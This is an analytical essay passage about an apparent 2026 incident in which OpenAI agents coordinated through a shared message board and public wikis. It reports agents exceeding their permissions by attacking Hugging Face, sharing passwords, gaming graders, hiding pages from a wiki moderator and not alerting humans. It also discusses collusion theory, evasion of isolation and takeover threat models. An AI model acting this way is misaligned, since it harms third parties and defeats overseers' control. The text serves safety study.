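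Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely stopped them. One agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes another that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It took the message for permission, and didn't need any loyalty to the group to act on it.

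Some agents refused. After reading the board, one concluded, "Clearly unethical. We won't." In another case, an agent planned to email the owner of a private dataset to request access, using a computer that the agents had broken into. It asked the others first and dropped the plan when one of them vetoed the email as manipulative.

A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. One decided that reporting exposed passwords was not its task. Others saw no obvious way to reach anyone and did not look for one, and some agents posted their concerns on the message board instead.

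Human plots of this size seldom stay secret. If 1,200 human plotters each had the assumed 1% chance of informing, independently of the others, they would all keep quiet only about six times in a million. The agents had no simple way to report, so their silence does not prove loyalty. It fits the guess that agents treat reporting, like safety in the sepsis task, as somebody else's job.

### What the investigators could check

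Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them extremely long, and 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them fragments of files. They could not read it all in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and spot-checked the results. The analysis agents made errors, and the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice them. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the activity was. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them.

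The investigators had the analysis agents trace 100 randomly chosen messages, and in 93 cases they found the exact action that sent the message, so the figures for the group's size are probably about right. The findings about motives and the absence of free riding depend much more on the model's judgement.

It is also hard to tell how much the coordination achieved. By 13 July, the agents had found no general way past the grader they imagined, and some of their joint work may have been a distraction. But a lone agent could not have completed some of the experiments, because the results arrived after the agent that started them had shut down.

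OpenAI set the dates, supplied the data and could remove confidential details from the text. The investigators had no access to the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. They acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that this influenced some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

### OpenAI's explanation

In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of circumstances. The agents had impossible tasks and seldom gave up, and those that could work for longer were more likely to end up on the board. Training had also rewarded some cheating. In one training task, an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing the original found a way to copy it and received a high reward.

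OpenAI explains the communication as a side effect of training for teamwork. It trains its models to divide a task among several agents, which talk through an official tool. The company believes the models generalised from this, so agents looked for others to work with even without the tool. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

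If OpenAI is right, training for teamwork can give agents the motive to cooperate that Tomasello thinks humans owe to evolution, and agents may then cooperate where nobody wants them to. Outsiders cannot easily test this explanation. A researcher suggested something similar to Wijk and colleagues, but their investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

The agents also lacked the safeguards that OpenAI gives to customers' agents. In a later test, running the model with ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce its tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. The company had also missed several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to agents using the store as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run.

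### A German wiki and other meeting places

Several weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, other OpenAI agents had started to meet on the public internet. On 4 September, independent researchers Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen reported that they had found about 18,000 posts by agents on DSEwiki, a disused German wiki for software developers. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the researchers think that the agents had a task that involved looking up facts on the web, and that OpenAI had meant to let them read websites but not write on them.

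The agents seem to have been short of time, so they left one another answers, as the copies in Tan and colleagues' wiki quiz later did. According to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, the agents began posting on the wiki on 24 May, and a human moderator noticed on 2 June. They made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. Business Today (2026) reports that the moderator spent at least a few minutes every evening for six weeks deleting their pages one by one.

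On 19 June, agents noticed that the moderator was working through the pages in alphabetical order, so they made backup copies with titles that began with "ZZZ". Premise (2) was supposed to be safest for joint action that meets resistance. The resistance here came from only one volunteer, who probably didn't know who they were dealing with, but the agents changed their plan in response and told one another about the change.

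Nobody has established how so many agents came to choose the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that the model may have learned about it in training. There is also a hint that it was a focal point. When the researchers asked Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which old forums and wikis agents might be able to write on, the second wiki it listed was UseModWiki, the software that DSEwiki appears to run on. If a model from another company names the same software so readily, agents may not have needed a tip to look for sites that use it.

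The evidence about motives is weaker than in the Hugging Face case, because the researchers could read the agents' posts but not their reasoning. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports 3,700 names that agents gave themselves, but the number of agents may differ, since one agent can use several names. Only three posts called the group a "swarm". OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own.

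How long OpenAI had known is disputed. The researchers say its employees repeatedly visited the wiki after the posts began, according to CPO Magazine's *Security Researchers Say OpenAI Agents Took Over a German Message Board*. Reuters' unnamed sources, whom Willison quotes, said OpenAI had learned of the case weeks earlier and that some people there, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one.

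Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers soon found more websites where agents had communicated. In one example from *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026), agents made close to 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki between May and July, leaving links to help one another. In another, agents exchanged more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites about a question on cancer statistics in Iowa. The researchers believe these agents were separate from the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

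Agents from other companies have done this too. The law firm Steptoe reports that in hacking tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, separate runs used a public page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, as a message board. Most of the runs used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, so the cause is unlikely to be specific to OpenAI's training.

### A takeover warning or cheating on a test?

OpenAI and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) both call the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". Cotra told Axios that the agents kept coordinating even after they had found the answers. They still expected the grader to reject those answers, so they had an ordinary reason to continue, and their coordination need not mean that the group had outgrown its task.

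Better evidence for the warning is that 66 of 100 joiners wanted shared computers or passwords. Agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them pass, and some wanted to make the "collective" more powerful in general. Control of other people's computers is useful for almost any goal, including taking power.

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* says few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls that people used to dismiss arguments about AI by saying the necessary progress would take "magic". Companies then made progress by ordinary means. Defenders of the argument from lack of community risk a similar mistake if they assume that machines can act together only by forming a society.

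The opposite reading is that the agents were cheating on a test on an enormous scale and were not plotting against anyone. OpenAI's technical report describes their actions as a by-product of trying to solve the tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often reasoned about how to get past automated checks, but very little about how to deceive humans. When Hugging Face cut off access, one agent concluded that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait. Neither account describes an agent that wanted to take power from humans, so the attack was not a revolt.

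The dramatic language may also deserve some discounting, because a company that sells AI may benefit from a story about how capable its models are. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's first disclosure was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". This objection is weaker against the later evidence, which outsiders helped to collect and which also shows the company ignoring warnings.

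The test-cheating reading fits the agents' motives better. But it barely supports the argument from lack of community, because agents that only wanted to pass a test still produced leaders, rules and volunteers within days. They recognised one another as "peers" and held one another to promises, which is part of what makes a community. They mostly lacked time, since few lasted more than several days, and their loyalty was hard to distinguish from a shared interest in beating the grader.

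An operator with a worse goal might get similar agents to organise in the same way. It is less clear whether agents would use that organisation against humans on their own initiative if it helped them finish a task. The agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether these agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, so the investigation cannot settle it.

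## Whether machines can be kept from forming collectives

OpenAI tried to keep its agents apart in July 2026 and failed. That counts against the conditional form of the argument from lack of community, which holds that machines are safe as long as people keep them separate. But OpenAI had left a software store that every sandbox could write to, so better separation might have worked. The idea of protecting people by dividing the machines dates back to Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot".

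### The national robots of *R.U.R.*

In Čapek's play, a single factory supplies robots to manufacturers and armies all over the world. In the second act the factory's director, Domin, reveals that robots have founded an organisation in Le Havre and appealed to robots everywhere. They have seized firearms, telegraphs, radio stations, railways and ships, and they outnumber people by at least a thousand to one. Domin thinks the revolt has failed, because the mail boat has arrived on time.

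Domin's remedy is to make more robots. Every country will have its own factory, and each factory will give its robots a different colour and language. People will also stir up trouble between the groups, so that "every Robot will hate every other Robot of a different factory mark".

Nobody gets to try the plan. Minutes later, Domin learns that the boat carried only leaflets ordering robots to kill all of humanity. It had arrived on time because robots are punctual. During the siege that follows, one of his colleagues regrets making the robots' faces so alike, but only because he finds a hundred thousand identical faces awful to look at.

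The plan assumes that robots could not learn one another's languages, that they would hate foreign robots more than they resented people, and that people could control this hatred once they had stirred it up. Governments in the play want robots for their armies, so robots that hated foreign robots would probably fight wars that also endangered people. The language barrier would be even weaker today, since one model can translate between dozens of languages.

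### Many different systems with narrow tasks

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, suggested a way to divide machines without making them hate one another. His *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022) responds to the view that several superintelligent systems would inevitably collude and act as one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines collusion between AI systems as cooperation that people do not want. If collusion were inevitable, people would gain nothing by having AI systems compete or criticise one another's work.

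Drexler listed conditions that make collusion easier or harder:

| Easier | Harder |
| --- | --- |
| Few systems | Many systems |
| The plan works even if some refuse | The plan fails if any refuse |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories, with some goals opposed |
| Free communication | A few fixed channels |
| Repeated dealings, with actions visible to all | One-off decisions that others can hardly observe |
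| Shared knowledge of the situation | Little shared knowledge |

Drexler argued that the conditions on the right are often good engineering anyway. Someone who wants a reliable answer might ask several different systems and have others look for mistakes. A system that treats every question as new cannot remember a favour and return it. Training for a narrow task can also leave out much of what a system would need to know to find partners. Drexler wanted to show that some arrangements prevent collusion, not that every group of AI systems would be safe. This is enough to refute the claim that collusion is inevitable.

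Having many systems helps prevent a conspiracy only if the plan needs nearly all of them. Suppose 20 different systems each independently go along with a plan 80% of the time. If the plan needs all 20, it succeeds about 1% of the time, but if it needs only 12, it succeeds 99% of the time. One reader of the essay objected that dictators keep their inner circles small because a large circle makes it easier for a rebel to gather enough support. Drexler replied that defectors make large conspiracies harder. Either can be right, depending on how many systems can refuse without the plan failing.

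Another reader pointed out that copies of one model may have no reason to betray each other. Drexler accepted that copies need special care and said that people should sometimes treat many copies as a single source of information. His proposal relies mainly on systems that are not copies, but companies now run huge numbers of copies of a few general-purpose models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly copies of one model with similar tasks, and they could exchange messages freely for days. Most of the conditions on the left of the table therefore applied to them, so the attack does not refute Drexler.

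### Programs that read each other's code

Yudkowsky expects separation of this kind to fail against more advanced AI. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals and predicts that they would cooperate with each other but not with humanity, because each would get more of what it wanted from a deal than from a fight. Any of them might break the deal, but Yudkowsky thinks they could solve this problem by reasoning about each other's code. One AI could commit itself to sharing half the universe with any AI that helped it, and another could check that the commitment was real. He says that human-level intelligences could not do this, so people could not join the deal.

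In a mathematical version of this idea, two programs read each other's code before playing a prisoner's dilemma. The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own, so two CliqueBots cooperate. But as *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out, CliqueBot rejects a program that behaves exactly as it does if the code is merely formatted differently.

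A more flexible program cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two programs of this kind will cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Let *P* be the statement that both programs cooperate. If a proof of *P* exists, both programs will find it and cooperate, so *P* will be true. The programs' code is enough to prove this. Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*. So a proof of *P* exists, and both programs cooperate.

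Real programs cannot search forever, but the result still holds if they can search for long enough proofs. A defector cannot exploit such a program, because there is no valid proof that a defector will cooperate. With the payoffs in the earlier example, a player that switched to a defecting program would get 4 instead of 7. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof checker Lean to verify results of this kind.

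The theorem shows that programs can trust each other without a shared history, promises or punishment, so trust does not require a community. Applying the theorem in practice is much harder. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament for programs that could read each other's code, analyzing code proved such a fragile method that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code.

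Language models can often tell from a program's code whether it will cooperate. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 game-playing programs and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time, even after the researchers removed comments and replaced names that gave hints. But people wrote these programs. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of weights, which nobody knows how to read in the same way.

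Agents might not need to read them perfectly. Suppose B tries to predict A's choice and does whatever it expects A to do. With the same payoffs, A does better by cooperating if B is right more than about 77% of the time, which is also the threshold for an evidential reasoner facing its twin. An accuracy of 88% would be enough, but nobody has shown that one model can predict another that well when the stakes are high.

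Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that had only partial information about each other, such as which family of models the other belonged to. The more the programs could learn about each other, the more cooperation was stable. Cooperation also did better in a simulation of evolution, where successful programs became more common. This supports Yudkowsky's view that knowing how one another work helps AI systems cooperate, and equally supports Drexler's advice to limit what they know.

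### How capable the machines would have to be

Yudkowsky replied to Drexler's essay that there was "a certain hubris" in expecting 20 entities much smarter than oneself to turn on each other when they could all gain by cooperating. Drexler responded that dismissing a promising approach to safety required something like a theorem. Yudkowsky did not think anyone would produce one. He conceded that relatively weak AI systems might fail to cooperate, but he doubted that they could stop the stronger ones that somebody else would build six months later.

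Drexler answered that systems with limited tasks could still be extremely good at engineering design and planning, and could help people build strong defences first. He has also said that his argument does not assume limited intelligence. One later commenter agreed with Drexler about large, carefully designed groups but thought two unconstrained superintelligences would almost certainly collude.

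Yudkowsky's argument depends on AI systems having lasting goals and understanding each other much better than people understand them. They must also be able to gain that understanding from whatever information people let them have. The theorem does not establish this last condition, because it assumes that each program has the other's full code. Drexler's argument depends on people building useful systems that stay different from one another and know little about their situation, and doing so in time to protect against developers who don't take such care.

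Yudkowsky's claim is more plausible for superintelligent systems than for current models, though nobody can yet test how superintelligent systems would behave. The agents of 2026 did not have to prove anything about each other's code because they could leave notes. For agents like these, the practical question is whether people can and will keep them apart.

### Isolation

Putting 20,000 agents in separate sandboxes cuts about 200 million possible links between pairs, but one service that they can all write to reconnects every pair. Removing such a service makes agents safer but less useful, and an agent with no outside connection cannot book a flight or check a supplier's prices.

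In response to the attack, OpenAI began building stricter sandboxes and adding network controls, so that breaking into one system would not by itself give access to the internet or the rest of the company. It paused part of the training of the models it was preparing for release, and its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold in late August. The company reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

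A developer may accept these drawbacks for a hacking test that lasts a week, but a company that sells agents to do office work has much less reason to. Strict isolation is therefore most realistic for tests and dangerous research, and the July incident shows that it can fail even in those settings. It also does not prevent correlated choice, which requires no communication.

### Variety

A company could instead run its agents on several different models. This resembles Domin's plan, except that the agents would not be made to hate each other. The main cost is training. As Hammond and colleagues note, a developer can spread the cost of one model over millions of copies. If a model costs $1 billion to train and the developer runs a million copies, training costs $1,000 per copy. If the same million copies were split among ten models that each cost $1 billion, it would cost $10,000 per copy.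 Legitimate teams of agents may also work less smoothly if their members have different habits.

Some evidence suggests that mixing different models reduces collusion. In the wiki quiz, groups that mixed two models colluded less than groups of one model because the two models chose different page titles. But mixing does little in a very large group. If 1,280 copies came from ten models in equal numbers, there would still be 128 copies of each, as many as in the largest groups that Tan and colleagues tested, which on average colluded the most.

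Rivalry doesn't reliably prevent machines from forming collectives either. In 2017, many German petrol stations began using software that adjusts prices automatically. Hammond and colleagues cite a study which found that this raised profit margins by 28% in areas where two stations competed for the same drivers. The researchers inferred collusion from the prices, so the study doesn't show how the programs achieved it.

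Variety might do more good if the models differ in their willingness to join a revolt. Suppose each model has a 5% chance of being willing, independently of the others, and a revolt needs 60% of all copies. If every copy runs on one model, the risk is 5%. If the copies are split equally among ten models, at least six of the ten have to be willing, and the chance of that is about three in a million. However, the chance that at least one of the ten is willing rises to 40%. So variety protects well against a revolt that needs a majority, but it raises the risk if one willing model can do great harm by itself. Real models also resemble one another, so the protection would be weaker than in this example.

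### Training agents to refuse

OpenAI concluded that its agents "are not thoroughly discerning about whom they collaborate with". In August, it was building training exercises to teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions and stick to their task even when other agents are persuasive. It was also expanding the rewards for stopping safely when a task is impossible. These rewards may matter as much as the exercises, because OpenAI's models had solved almost none of the tasks discussed on the July message board.

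A suspicious agent works less well with others, though. If one message in a thousand is unauthorised and the agent wrongly rejects 1% of legitimate messages, it will reject about ten legitimate messages for each unauthorised one it receives. An agent that has learned to stop may also give up on tasks it could have finished. And if unauthorised communication is a side effect of training for teamwork, as OpenAI believes, developers will be training the same model both to cooperate readily and to refuse.

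The best evidence so far is about instructions rather than training. The wiki quiz's rule against sharing answers affected some models much more than others. Copies of Qwen3-32B posted answers four to six times as often without the rule as with it, but copies of Qwen3-8B still took 62% of their chances to collude when the rule was in place. Training could make models refuse more dependably than a sentence in the instructions does, but the quiz did not test that.

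The July incident shows that agents can refuse when they recognise that something is wrong. A few went further and took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. Their aim was better than their opponents', but developers probably don't want agents to settle such disputes by damaging things.

Training also protects only against the models that receive it. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it and may be able to remove its reluctance.

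### The demand for agents that work together

These measures all conflict with a growing business. OpenAI trains agents to work in teams and offers them to customers. Hammond and colleagues expect autonomous, adaptive systems to have an advantage over systems that wait for a person. As companies use such agents more widely, agents from different companies will meet more often.

Engineers are already working on how agents should find one another. Schott and Williams (2026) presented *AI Agent Discovery* at a March 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Schott works for Deutsche Telekom and Williams for the network company Infoblox. They noted that "Agents can't interact if they don't know about each other" and proposed using the domain name system, the directory that computers use to find the address behind a website's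 name. An organisation would list its agents at a standard place under its own name, where other agents would know to look. One of their aims was to stop a few companies from locking customers into private directories.

Interest in this work is broad. The Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* (2026) mentions related work at three other bodies, including the World Wide Web Consortium. The agenda in the IETF's *Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named entities (DAWN)* (2026) lists speakers from Huawei Canada and China Mobile at a July session on discovery.

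The IETF has since approved a working group to design ways to find agents within a local network, within an organisation, or between organisations that already trust one another. For example, a customer's software could ask for all the agents in a shop. The group's charter, *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), excludes searching the wider internet for now. It also excludes managing agents' identities and judging whether to trust them, apart from securing the listings themselves.

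Such a directory would not help an agent in a properly sealed sandbox, but agents with internet access would no longer have to guess where to find one another. It could also make it easier to keep agents separate, because an operator could allow its agents to contact only listed partners. But an agent that has learned to distrust unauthorised instructions needs some way to tell who is authorised, and the charter leaves most of that to others. Agents may therefore have a common standard for finding one another before they have a common way to decide whom to trust.

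Preventing collusion is also only part of the problem. Hammond and colleagues describe two other ways in which groups of agents fail. Agents with the same goal may not manage to coordinate, and agents with different goals may come into conflict. Seven things make these failures more likely:

- Some agents have information that others lack.
- Small changes in how agents are connected can transform the behaviour of the whole group.
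- Competition can favour agents with undesirable traits.
- Agents that react to one another can get into feedback loops.
- Agents may be unable to make promises that others can trust.
- A group can develop abilities or goals that none of its members has.
- Connected agents give attackers new ways in.

In 2011, two simple programs selling the same biology textbook on Amazon kept adjusting their prices in response to each other's until both prices reached about $24 million. The programs were not colluding, and a little communication might have prevented the mistake.

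Keeping agents apart can prevent some failures but make others more likely. Hammond and colleagues recommend testing agents in groups, and they noted in 2025 that developers were still testing AI systems in isolation. A developer that relies on separation has less reason to run group tests, so it may first learn how its agents behave together when the separation fails.
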